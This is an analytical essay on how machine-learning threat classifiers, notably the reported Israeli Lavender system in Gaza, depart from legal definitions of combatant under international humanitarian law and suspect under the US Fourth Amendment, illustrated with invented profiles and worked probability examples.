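# How learned threat categories depart from the legal definitions of combatant and suspect

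## What do "combatant" and "suspect" mean in law, and what does a classifier produce?

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police departments use classifiers to pick out people who may be militants, threats or criminal suspects. A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories after training on past examples. Here it usually uses fused behavioural data, meaning records of calls, movements, contacts, devices and official files joined into one profile per person or phone. Its output is a label such as "militant" or "suspect". The law has corresponding categories, which decide whether a soldier may shoot at someone or a police officer may stop him in the street. Lawyers apply a legal definition, which sets conditions about what the person does or what role he holds. A classifier instead learns whatever separates one group of training examples from another, so its label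 may agree with the legal answer but is not guaranteed to.

A hypothetical man can serve as a test case. He lives in territory governed by an armed group and works as a driver for its ministry of public works. He belongs to a chat group that includes several fighters, and he has changed phones four times in the past year. A state at war with the armed group collects records on everyone in the territory.

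### Whom an army may attack

International humanitarian law, or the rules of war, starts from a duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Article 48 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires the parties to a conflict to do this at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 43 defines a party's armed forces as all the organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to it. Their members are combatants, except for medical personnel and chaplains, so even an army cook is a combatant. Combatants have the right to fight, and the enemy may attack them whatever they are doing, unless they have surrendered, been captured or been too badly wounded to fight.

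Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion, as people who belong neither to the armed forces nor to a spontaneous uprising against an invader. Article 51(3) protects them from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

The driver belongs to no state's army, and the Protocol governs wars between states, whereas his is between a state and an armed group. Such fighting generally falls under Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions and, where it applies, a second Protocol, which repeats the protection of civilians and its exception. Courts have also treated the exception as customary law. Israel's High Court did so in 2006, including the words "for such time". But no treaty explains what taking a direct part means.

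The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to fill that gap in 2009 with its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The Guidance consists of recommendations, and some governments read the law differently. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. The Guidance is useful here because it breaks the law into legal elements, the separate conditions that make up a definition, and illustrates each with cases.

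The first question about the driver is whether he is a member of the armed group. A group that governs territory has offices, clinics and tax collectors as well as fighters, and in the ICRC's view only the fighting wing counts as its armed forces. A person belongs to that wing if he has a "continuous combat function", which means a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. Someone whom the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight can hold such a role before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and people who buy or smuggle weapons do not, however much the group depends on them, unless they also take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC rules out "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error, arbitrariness or abuse" as grounds for membership. A job with the ministry of public works therefore does not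 make someone a member, and belonging to a chat group is an even weaker ground.

The ICRC accepts that a combat function can sometimes be inferred from uniforms, distinctive signs or certain weapons. It can also be inferred from conclusive behaviour, meaning a pattern of fighting, as when someone has repeatedly taken part in attacks in circumstances that point to a standing role. A fighter who moves permanently to administrative work becomes a civilian again, even if he never announces it.

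If the driver has no combat function, he remains a civilian, and the state may attack him only while he is directly participating in hostilities. Direct participation refers to specific acts, each of which must pass three tests.

Under the ICRC's first test, the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure legally protected people or destroy legally protected objects. Military harm need not be violent. Clearing the enemy's mines, tapping its high command's phones and reporting its troops' position for an attack all meet the threshold. Cutting off a town's electricity does not if it has no military effect, and neither does refusing to inform for one side, whatever the motive.

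The second test, direct causation, removes far more people from the category. The harm must follow from the act in one causal step, or the act must be an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm. The second branch covers the whole crew of a drone strike, including the people who collect the data and relay the orders. The test excludes everyone who only builds up the capacity to fight. It does not depend on whether a person is indispensable. People who finance or manufacture weapons may be essential to a war but still cause harm only indirectly, while one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could have managed without him. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, describe the financier, the transporter and the assembler of bomb components as outside the system in which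 people make the operative decisions about harm.

The ICRC illustrates this test with a civilian truck driver. A driver who delivers ammunition to an active firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who hauls the same ammunition from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone, is not. The enemy may attack the truck in both cases because ammunition is a military objective. In the second case, however, it must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when weighing whether the attack is proportionate.

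The last requirement, belligerent nexus, is that the act must be specifically designed to harm one party to the conflict in support of another. A shoot-out between police and bank robbers during a war does not meet this requirement, and neither does stealing army equipment for private use. Civilians who block a strategic road to cover the retreat of insurgents meet it, but refugees who block the same road without that purpose do not. The ICRC judges purpose by the design of the act or operation and gives no weight to private feelings, so a man who participates under duress may still lose his protection. An exception protects people who have no idea what part they are playing, such as a driver who does not know that his cargo includes a remote-controlled bomb.

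A civilian who participates directly in hostilities loses protection from attack during the act itself, while preparing for that specific act, and while travelling to and from it. Protection returns once the person has physically separated from the operation, for instance by hiding his weapon and resuming other activities. Critics call this a "revolving door". The ICRC accepts the name but defends the rule as an integral part of the law, because civilians' behaviour depends on constantly changing circumstances. In its view, even repeated participation in the past does not allow a reliable prediction of what a civilian will do next. Members of an armed group's fighting wing, by contrast, remain open to attack for as long as they hold that function, because otherwise irregular fighters would have periods of protection that regular soldiers never get.

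Article 50(1) of the Protocol also requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat him as one. The ICRC applies the same presumption to doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation and, with greater force, to doubt about whether he has joined an armed group. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object, and Article 57(2)(b) requires them to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were mistaken. According to the ICRC, how much certainty an attacker needs depends on the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation and the harm that an error would be likely to cause to the attacker's own forces and to protected people. This standard differs from reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

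On the facts given so far, the driver is a civilian and the state may not attack him, because none of those facts describes a hostile act or shows a fighting role.

### Whom the police may stop

If the driver lived in an American city, the question would fall under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. American courts ordinarily require police to have probable cause for an arrest, but only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, for a brief stop. The lower standard comes from a 1968 Supreme Court decision, abridged in LibreTexts' *Terry v. Ohio (1968)*.

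The facts of *Terry* show what the lower standard requires. In October 1963, a Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, noticed two men on a street corner. He had never seen them before and could not say precisely what first drew his attention. He watched for ten to twelve minutes as they took turns walking past the same shop window, looking in, turning back to look again, and then conferring. They made about a dozen trips in all. A third man spoke to them and left, and they walked off in the same direction. McFadden concluded that they were preparing a robbery and might be armed. He asked the three men their names, got a mumbled reply, and patted them down, finding revolvers on two of them.

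The Court upheld the search. It held that a police officer may pat down a person's outer clothing when unusual conduct leads him reasonably to conclude that crime "may be afoot" and that the person may be armed and dangerous. In judging whether the officer acted reasonably, courts must give weight to the specific inferences he draws from the facts in light of his experience, but none to an "inchoate and unparticularized suspicion or 'hunch'". The National Constitution Center's *Terry v. Ohio (1968)* summarises the ruling as allowing police to stop a person they reasonably suspect of a crime, and to frisk him if they reasonably believe he is armed. According to Justia's *Detention Short of Arrest*, the Court has since held that an anonymous tip without corroboration does not justify a stop, even when the tip is about a gun.

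Justice William O. Douglas's dissent is a good guide to the higher standard, probable cause. To arrest or search someone without a warrant, he wrote, officers must have facts about that person that would have satisfied a magistrate. The facts must also point to a particular offence, so the same conduct could meet the standard for one crime but not for another. Douglas thought McFadden would have had probable cause if the charge had been loitering. But the charge was carrying concealed weapons, and nothing McFadden saw in ten minutes of pacing showed a weapon.

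Both standards require facts about the individual because a stop, like an arrest, restrains that person's liberty, and because a judge must be able to examine the grounds afterwards. The majority spoke of an "objective evidentiary justification". McFadden could provide one by listing what the men did and explaining how it fitted preparation for a robbery.

*Terry* also gives some support to the defenders of pattern-finding software. The Court accepted that the men's acts, each perhaps innocent in itself, together justified further investigation, so combining harmless details is a legitimate way to arrive at suspicion. But McFadden had watched these particular men himself, and he had a theory that connected their acts to a crime. An officer who knew only that the driver often changes phones and talks to people considered suspicious would find it hard to name the crime.

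### How a classifier arrives at a score

A classifier learns from examples. Here, each example is a profile of one person, which the developers have turned into a list of features. Features are recorded traits expressed as numbers, such as how many times he changed phones, how many of his contacts appear on a watch list, or how often he visited a certain building. Some or all of the examples also carry a label, such as "militant", which is the answer the program has to learn to reproduce. It matters a great deal who decides that a person in the training file is a militant, and on what evidence, but the program receives the label only as a 1 or a 0.

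One of the simplest classifiers, logistic regression, gives every feature a weight, multiplies each of a person's values by its weight, and adds up the results together with a fixed starting value. With invented weights, the driver's sum might look like this:

| Feature | Driver's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares a chat group with a labelled militant (yes = 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
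| Changes of phone in the past year | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of calls that go to contacts of labelled militants | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Weekly visits to buildings that labelled militants also visit | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Starting value | | | −5.0 |
| Total | | | 1.5 |

The program then converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For z = 1.5, this gives the driver a score of 0.82.

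Training sets the weights. The program starts with arbitrary weights, scores every labelled example and compares each score, s, with the label. When the label is 1, the penalty for that example is −log(s); when it is 0, the penalty is −log(1 − s). A wrong score near 0 or 1 therefore adds far more to the total penalty than a wrong score near 0.5. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling. Phone changes end up with a weight of 0.6 because, other features being equal, people with the label changed phones more often than people without it. The calculation doesn't take into account why they changed phones. Larger models replace the simple sum with a much more complicated calculation, and nobody can see how they reach a score by reading a table of weights, but training still adjusts them until their scores fit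 the labels.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a person. The driver is flagged at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people the agency is looking for, but also more people it is not looking for. The people who run the system decide how to balance these false flags against missed targets. The classifier's learned category is the set of people it actually flags at the chosen threshold. The system may label them "militant", but the label adds no condition beyond those already in the weights and the threshold.

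The best-known system of this type is Lavender, an Israeli military tool that rates residents of Gaza. Human Rights Watch examined it in a 2024 question-and-answer document on the digital tools Israel uses there. Without access to the tool, the organisation relied on press reports, a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel (then head of the signals intelligence unit 8200), and a February 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI and data science. The presentation described a program "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The Israeli military has acknowledged something like Lavender only in general terms, as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources".

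On that evidence, the tool gives each person a numerical score for suspected membership of an armed group, and officers, according to press reports, set the threshold above which they may mark someone as a target. The presentation described a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Ordinarily, a program is trained on examples of both militants and non-militants. Here it is trained on a set of people whom the military already suspects of belonging to a militant group, and a much larger set whom nobody has classified. It looks for traits that distinguish the first set, then searches for them in the second. This suits intelligence agencies, which keep files on suspects but seldom on people they have cleared, so the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch concludes that the process rests to a large degree on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This is a judgement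 about the method; the organisation could not measure the tool's errors.

Sariel's book describes traits that could raise suspicion, including a person's social connections, membership of a chat group with someone the military already associates with militants, and repeated changes of phone or address. The invented driver has at least two of these three. Nobody outside the military can say whether Lavender uses these traits or how heavily it weighs them.

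### Resemblance and conduct

If the developers have checked that scores match frequencies, the driver's 0.82 means that about 82 in 100 people in the data with profiles like his carried the label. This is different from an 82 per cent chance that he is a lawful target. Those 82 people may have had a continuous combat function, worked in the same ministry, or had a cousin in the fighting wing, depending on what the label meant when somebody attached it.

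Small changes to the story show how loosely the score can be tied to the legal elements. If the driver leaves his phone at home one night and takes a load of rockets to a crew at the front that is waiting to fire them, he is directly participating in hostilities under the ICRC's tests. The enemy may attack him on the way there and, as long as the return remains part of the operation, on the way back. Yet none of the four features in the table changes. If instead a handset that broke in the original story keeps working, he has three phone changes instead of four. His total falls to 0.9 and his score to 0.71, below the threshold of 0.8, so he drops off the list, although he is a civilian with the same legal position in both versions.

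Purpose is even harder to find in the records. The chat feature takes the value 1 whether the driver joined the group to coordinate attacks or to see his brother's family photographs. Belligerent nexus depends on that kind of difference. An analyst who read the messages might quickly tell why he joined, but the feature records only membership.

A classifier can still help someone who has to apply the law. The ICRC permits inferences from behaviour, and a model could in principle follow the legal definition fairly closely if its features recorded hostile acts and its labels came from people who had applied the three tests. A score can also give officers a reason to look more closely at someone, with the legal question decided only on what they then find. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population creates a presumption that people are military objectives, when the law presumes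 that they are civilians. This argument is strong where a flag is enough to put someone on a target list, but weaker where officers must establish the legal elements afresh from other evidence before they act.

The threshold fits the law no better than the score does. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that an attack requires one particular level of certainty, "certain enough", and argue that it misdescribes how armed forces choose targets. A classifier's cut-off is such a level. It stays at 0.8 whether the driver is asleep at home and a surveillance team has a week to watch him, or his truck is approaching a checkpoint at speed. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, finds the same tension throughout the law of targeting, which leaves a "reasonable commander" a wide margin of judgement, while AI systems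 need precise parameters. He expects the law to become more exact as a result. How exact it is today is disputed, but even its loosest terms concern what a person does, in what role, when and to what end, whereas the driver's score measures how closely his records resemble those of people whom an agency had already put in the file.

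## How does a legal category become a training label?

The driver's score depended on his resemblance to people whom an agency had already labeled as militants. A "continuous combat function" is a lasting fighting role, which someone has to infer from evidence about what a person does in the group and can't simply copy from a record. An agency could ask analysts who know the law to make that judgment for every training example, but this would take a great deal of work, since a classifier may need thousands of examples. It is much quicker to give the label "militant" to everyone in the lists of suspected members, captured payrolls and arrest files that the agency already has.

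Each list has its own criteria for who goes on it. Human Rights Watch notes that Israeli military law in the occupied territories allows the army to ban associations as "hostile organizations". In the West Bank the army has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups, and it has detained people merely for belonging to or identifying with such groups. Human Rights Watch warns that if Lavender's developers trained it on definitions this broad, the tool would be more likely to pick out civilians, though it does not claim that they did.

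If the agency captured the pay records of the government the driver works for and treated everyone in them as a member of the armed group, he would appear in the training file as a militant himself.

### Who was in Lavender's training file

The fullest public account of such a file concerns Lavender and comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published jointly with the news site Local Call. Abraham relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting tools. The Guardian ran a similar story at the same time, but The Washington Times (2024) reported that it drew on the same six accounts, so it does not confirm them independently. The Washington Times also described Abraham as "not a dispassionate observer", because he had written that Israel bombed the home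 of a close friend. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

According to the officers, the army used to reserve the term "human target" for senior commanders, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence about each one before the army could attack him at home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. It now had to find tens of thousands of people, and it had not routinely tracked the junior ones before the war. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," said a senior officer whom Abraham calls B.

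The officers said that Lavender filled this gap. It processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The developers had trained it on data about known operatives of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its formal purpose was to mark suspected members of the two groups' military wings.

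Lavender's training data seems to have included people who were not militants. One source, who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender, told Abraham that the team had used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He said the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who put out fires and dig people out of rubble. He worried that a tool trained on these people's communications would be more likely to select other civilians in Gaza who communicate in similar ways. He is the only source for this claim, and there is no public figure for the share of such people in the training data.

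If he is right, the label departed from the legal definition before training began, because working for a ministry does not make someone a member of the fighting wing. Some of the ministry's employees may also have fought, but the payroll cannot show which ones.

Another of Abraham's sources asked about two hard cases, someone who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things" and a former member of Hamas. The ICRC's tests cover both, but an analyst who knows them still has to find out what the person does now, and can then label that person only as a 1 or a 0.

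### The check that found 90 per cent

According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

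Affiliation is a much looser condition than the legal one. Hamas governed Gaza, so people could be affiliated with it as clerks, police officers or firefighters, and a check for affiliation would count each of them as a correct hit. Abraham's article is inconsistent about what the staff tested. In one passage the 90 per cent refers to affiliation with Hamas, but in another the remaining 10 per cent "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". If the staff tested for membership of the military wing, they came closer to the legal condition, but they would still have had to ask whether each person had a combat function. Nobody has published the question the staff were answering or the evidence they used.

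The answers to the two questions could differ widely. Suppose a tool flags 100 people, 90 of them are affiliated with the organisation, and a fifth of those 90 work only in its civilian ministries. At most 72 of the 100 then belong to the fighting wing, but a check for affiliation would still count 90 of the flags as correct.

A hand check also depends on what the checkers know. If they consulted the same intelligence lists that had supplied the training labels, they would have confirmed the lists' mistakes along with the correct entries. Lie detection researchers have had a similar dispute. Asonov and colleagues trained a model on 2,094 recordings of polygraph screenings, with the examiners' conclusions as labels. When critics objected, Asonov and colleagues replied that they had found and corrected 30 problematic conclusions before training the final model. Kotsoglou and colleagues answer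 in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* that a corrected label is still a human examiner's opinion, and that nobody knows which of the people screened were lying. An army can sometimes get better evidence, for example when it captures someone and learns what he did. No one has reported that the staff who checked Lavender used such evidence.

The army also seems to have changed the settings after the check. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more targets. At its peak, he said, the system produced 37,000 potential targets, but the number kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broader, the system flagged civil defence staff and police officers, who B. said help the Hamas government but "don't really endanger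 soldiers".

B. seems to describe two different changes as one. Lowering the threshold keeps the same labels but also selects people whose records look less like the training examples. Broadening the definition means labelling more kinds of people as militants and retraining the model. His account does not make clear whether the army did one, the other or both. In either case, the 90 per cent figure would no longer have applied unless the staff repeated the check, because their sample came from people Lavender had selected under the earlier settings.

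In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, takes the reported 10 per cent error rate to mean that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified as members of Hamas. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, but that figure covers only people whom the checkers would have rejected. If they were checking for affiliation, it leaves out any civilians who worked for Hamas's government.

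It is harder to say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked because of a score, since the sources' accounts of the timing do not fit together well. An officer whom Abraham calls E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Others dated the blanket approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, and one said it took a few more weeks to enter everyone on them into the systems that tracked targets to their homes.

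### The army's reply

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected the central claim in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It called the tool "simply a database" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The version published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) begins with an extra sentence that calls some of the claims "baseless in fact".

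The army also said that it treats a person as a lawful target if he is a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly participates in hostilities. This test is narrower than affiliation with Hamas, and it excludes a civil defence worker who has no other role. According to the statement, army directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. If analysts do this, an overly broad label in the training data wastes their time but does not determine whom the army attacks. The officers who spoke to Abraham said that nobody examined junior militants this way in the early weeks. The army and the officers therefore agree that a score alone does not make a person a lawful target, but they disagree about whether anyone made the further checks.

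The denial is hard to reconcile with a private lecture that the head of AI in the army's Unit 8200 gave a year earlier, in February 2023. In that lecture, on which Human Rights Watch relied, he explained that his team ranked the results and determined the threshold. He also said that the program had helped to find commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021, and that people "of flesh and blood" made the final decisions. The army may regard a ranking as a lead and not an identification, which could make its statement literally true, or the lecture may have been about a different tool. Either way, the lecture supports only the general design that Abraham's sources described. The officer did not mention ministry staff in the training data, and the IDF's statement did not address the training data or the sample check.

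Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Sylvia adds that even a tool that only sorts and links intelligence would count as a decision support system. Analysts would still need to know how it connects people to militants and how reliable those connections are.

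### Learning from known members only

Human Rights Watch links Lavender, or a tool like it, to positive-unlabelled learning because of the same presentation. Andersin instead describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning, in which developers label examples of every class. Nobody outside the army can determine which description is correct. Positive-unlabelled learning is still useful to examine because it shows what a model can and cannot learn from a list of suspects alone.

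The method rests on a short piece of probability. Let x stand for a person's recorded features. "Member" means that the person really belongs to the armed group, and "labelled" means that the agency has him in its file as a militant. Suppose that the agency makes no false accusations, so that everyone with a label is a member. The chance that a person with features x carries a label is then the chance that he is a member, multiplied by the chance that the agency has found him if he is one:

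P(labelled | x) = P(labelled | member, x) · P(member | x)

Now add the assumption that the known members are a random sample of all members. Every member then has the same chance, c, of being in the file, whatever his features are. The equation becomes

P(labelled | x) = c · P(member | x)

A model can estimate the left-hand side from the file, because it only has to learn to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones. Since c is the same for everybody, the people most likely to carry a label are also the most likely to be members, so the model ranks people correctly even though it has never seen a confirmed civilian. If c is 0.2, a person with a 10 per cent chance of carrying a label has a 50 per cent chance of being a member. To make that conversion, the agency has to know c, the share of all members it has already found. It can calculate c only if it knows how many members there are, and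 an agency searching for unknown members usually doesn't.

The assumption of a random sample is more troublesome, because agencies find the members they watch. So c varies with the features instead of being a single number. The invented figures below show the effect in three groups of 1,000 people each.

| Group | Members | Share of them already in the file | People with the label | Chance of a label |
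|---|---|---|---|---|
| In regular phone contact with commanders | 500 | 80% | 400 | 0.40 |
| Little phone contact with commanders | 500 | 4% | 20 | 0.02 |
| Living next to a base that the agency watches | 100 | 60% | 60 | 0.06 |

Half of the people in each of the top two groups are members, yet the model scores one group twenty times as high as the other. Residents near the base score three times as high as the people with little contact, although they are one-fifth as likely to be members. Training in effect treats the 480 unlabelled members in the middle row as evidence that people like them are not militants. The model has learned who resembles the members already under watch, and more data of the same kind would make its estimates more precise without correcting what they measure.

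B.'s remark that Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war suggests that Lavender may have been extrapolating from commanders to the ordinary fighters the army wanted it to find. Pre-war files would have held more commanders than ordinary fighters, and the developers may have taken most of their examples of militants from those files. This is an inference from a single remark, and the developers may have had other sources on junior members or corrected for the imbalance.

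### When a fifth of the labels are wrong

The derivation also assumed that only members have the label. The source from the data science team said this was not true of Lavender. Another invented territory illustrates the effect of such labels. It has 100,000 adults, of whom 4,000 are fighters and 1,000 work in civil defence. The agency has labelled a random fifth of each of these two groups as militants, which gives 800 fighters and 200 civil defence staff. A fifth of the 1,000 people labelled as militants therefore work in civil defence.

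The model can detect two patterns of phone use, and we assume for simplicity that nobody shows both. People with the on-call pattern receive short calls at any hour and then immediately travel somewhere. People with the closed-ring pattern call almost no numbers outside a small group.

| | On-call pattern | Closed-ring pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 400 | 3,000 |
| Civil defence staff | 900 | 50 |
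| Everyone else | 950 | 4,950 |
| Total | 2,250 | 8,000 |
| Chance of a label, as the agency labelled them | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Chance of a label, if only fighters had one | 3.6% | 7.5% |

The agency's file labels 260 of the 2,250 people with the on-call pattern as militants, of whom 80 are fighters and 180 are civil defence staff. The on-call pattern therefore scores higher than the closed-ring pattern. If the agency had labelled only fighters, the closed-ring pattern would have scored twice as high as the on-call pattern. The wrong labels reverse the order of the two patterns, as well as adding some civil defence staff to the list.

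If the agency flags the pattern with the higher score, it now flags 2,250 people, of whom 400, or 18 per cent, are fighters. Another 950 have no connection to either the armed group or civil defence. They might be midwives, electricians or taxi drivers, whom people also call at odd hours. The source was worried about these civilians, who were never in the training file but communicate like people who were.

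A check for affiliation would not reveal this, because it would count the 900 civil defence staff as correct along with the 400 fighters, making 58 per cent of the flags right. Collecting more labels under the same policy would not help either. The model would only get better at estimating the chance that a person is either a fighter or a civil defence worker, since that is what the label means in this file. The agency would have to remove the civil defence staff from the "militant" class and, ideally, keep them in the data as confirmed non-militants.

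### Recording facts and applying the rule afterwards

An agency that wanted better labels might build them from the legal elements. Its analysts would record whether each person has fired on troops, commands others who have, or carries ammunition to the front, and a fixed rule would turn those facts into a label. This seems more objective than asking analysts whether someone is a lawful target, and logically the two methods should give the same answers.

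Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested that expectation on much more harmless rules. They invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three things. The dog rule, for instance, banned any dog that was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or short texts.

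The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and divided them into groups. In the descriptive condition, participants did not see the rule and only said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant said yes to any of them. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Each item received labels from twenty people in each condition, and nobody labelled items for the same code in more than one condition.

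The answers of participants who only described the features yielded more violations than those of participants who judged the rule. Averaged over all items, the gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' judgements differed significantly on 37.8 per cent of the meal photographs but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. The gap widened on contested items, those on which at least a fifth of the describers disagreed with the rest. The judgements differed significantly on 63 per cent of contested meals.

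Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the describers simply lacked context, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. In a third condition, participants described the features knowing what the description was for, such as deciding whether clothes suit an office or school. Their answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged the rule. The vagueness of subjective words like "large" cannot be the only cause either, because the same proportion of people would then call a dog large in both conditions. For 11 of the 12 features, fewer people said that the feature was present when a finding of violation depended on it. The researchers suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt because a mistaken judgment, unlike a mistaken description, could harm someone, but they did not test this explanation directly.

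The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on both sets of labels and compared their output with fresh normative judgements. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often wrongly classified items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from randomly corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data.

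Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is correct in general, but in the law of targeting the benefit of the doubt is part of the rule. Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian. A procedure that records "carries ammunition: yes" on a close call, and then computes "militant", discards that doubt before the rule is applied. This is a reply to a military lawyer who might object that the describers could be right, since they applied the code without sympathy for anyone.

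It is unclear how well the numbers apply to intelligence work. The participants were not analysts or lawyers, and they were not under attack. Fear of missing an attacker could make analysts harsher when they judge than when they describe, which would reverse the gap. The researchers also chose features that require no specialist knowledge or guesses about anyone's state of mind. Belligerent nexus depends on purpose, so applying the ICRC's tests would be harder than deciding whether a dog is large. No direct replication appears to have been published.

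Developers of content filters still build labels from facts, partly so that each label can be explained. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for systems that screen images, annotators record only attributes of each image, and a fixed rule for each policy converts the attributes into "safe" or "unsafe". If a label changes when the policy does, anyone can trace the change to a particular clause. An agency that labelled people this way could at least show which facts led it to label each person a militant, which it can't do when its only reason is that the person's name was on a list.

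Experts can also disagree when they are asked the legal question directly. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators with training in French civil law read passages from court decisions and marked whether the court was applying a particular article of law without citing it. They gave different answers in 339 of 1,015 cases (33.4 per cent). A third lawyer decided the disputed cases and found that in 43.4 per cent of them the passage contained only facts or the parties' claims, with no reasoning by the court. These annotators had the judge's own words to read, which is more than an analyst has when inferring a man's role from his phone records. A file that gives only the final 1 or 0 does not show how often analysts disagreed about it.

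*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for moderating posts that combine images and text, handles missing evidence differently. When a decision depends on something the annotators cannot observe, such as the poster's intent or identity, they treat the case as undetermined or pass it on for adjudication. An intelligence agency could do the same, but many of the people on its lists would then have no label, because the records often omit their purpose and their role in the group.

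## Which behaviours stand in for legal status?

Phone and movement records rarely show a person's role or purpose, so a classifier has to work with the traits they do contain. Many of these are proxy features, which correlate with a legal status but are not part of its definition. For example, fighters may use prepaid phone cards to avoid leaving a name with the phone company, but owning one does not make someone a lawful target.

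How well a behaviour predicts that someone is a fighter depends on how many non-fighters share it. Suppose that 400 men in one district use prepaid cards and 300 of them are fighters. A program that flags every card user there is right three times out of four. In a neighbouring district, 1,000 men use the cards, but only 20 are fighters and most of the rest are migrant workers, so the same rule is right one time in fifty. By contrast, carrying rockets to a crew waiting to fire them is direct participation in hostilities in either district, however many people do it.

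A proxy can still be evidence. An investigator who finds that a man changes phones before every ambush has learned something about his role. The proxy's value as evidence depends on which legal element it could help to establish and what else someone would have to find out first.

### The reported proxies

According to +972 Magazine, Yossi Sariel's book gives shared chat groups and changes of phone or address as examples of the "hundreds and thousands" of features that a "target machine" much like Lavender could use. Sariel wanted to supply the machine with photographs, phone contacts, social media connections and battlefield information, because he considered more variety better. People would choose the features at first, and the machine would later identify others itself.

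The examples of prepaid cards and rifles come from *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report that draws on interviews and a workshop with 15 experts in February 2025. Those of age, sex and presence in a militant area come from accounts of American drone strikes, mostly by anonymous officials.

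None of these sources shows that a working classifier uses a particular trait. Sariel described a design, SIPRI's experts discussed hypothetical systems, and the officials described criteria that people had chosen.

| Proxy | Legal element it could bear on | What someone would still have to establish | Other people who share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat group shared with a known militant | Combat function, or a part in a coordinated operation | That he gives, takes or passes on orders for attacks | Relatives, colleagues, journalists |
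| New phone every few months | None directly, though it may suggest concealment | That he was concealing hostile acts or a fighting role | People who lose, break or lend their phones |
| Frequent changes of address | None directly, though it may suggest concealment | That he was hiding because of hostile acts or a fighting role | Families fleeing the fighting |
| Prepaid phone card | None directly, though it may suggest concealment | That he used it to prepare or direct attacks | Migrant workers |
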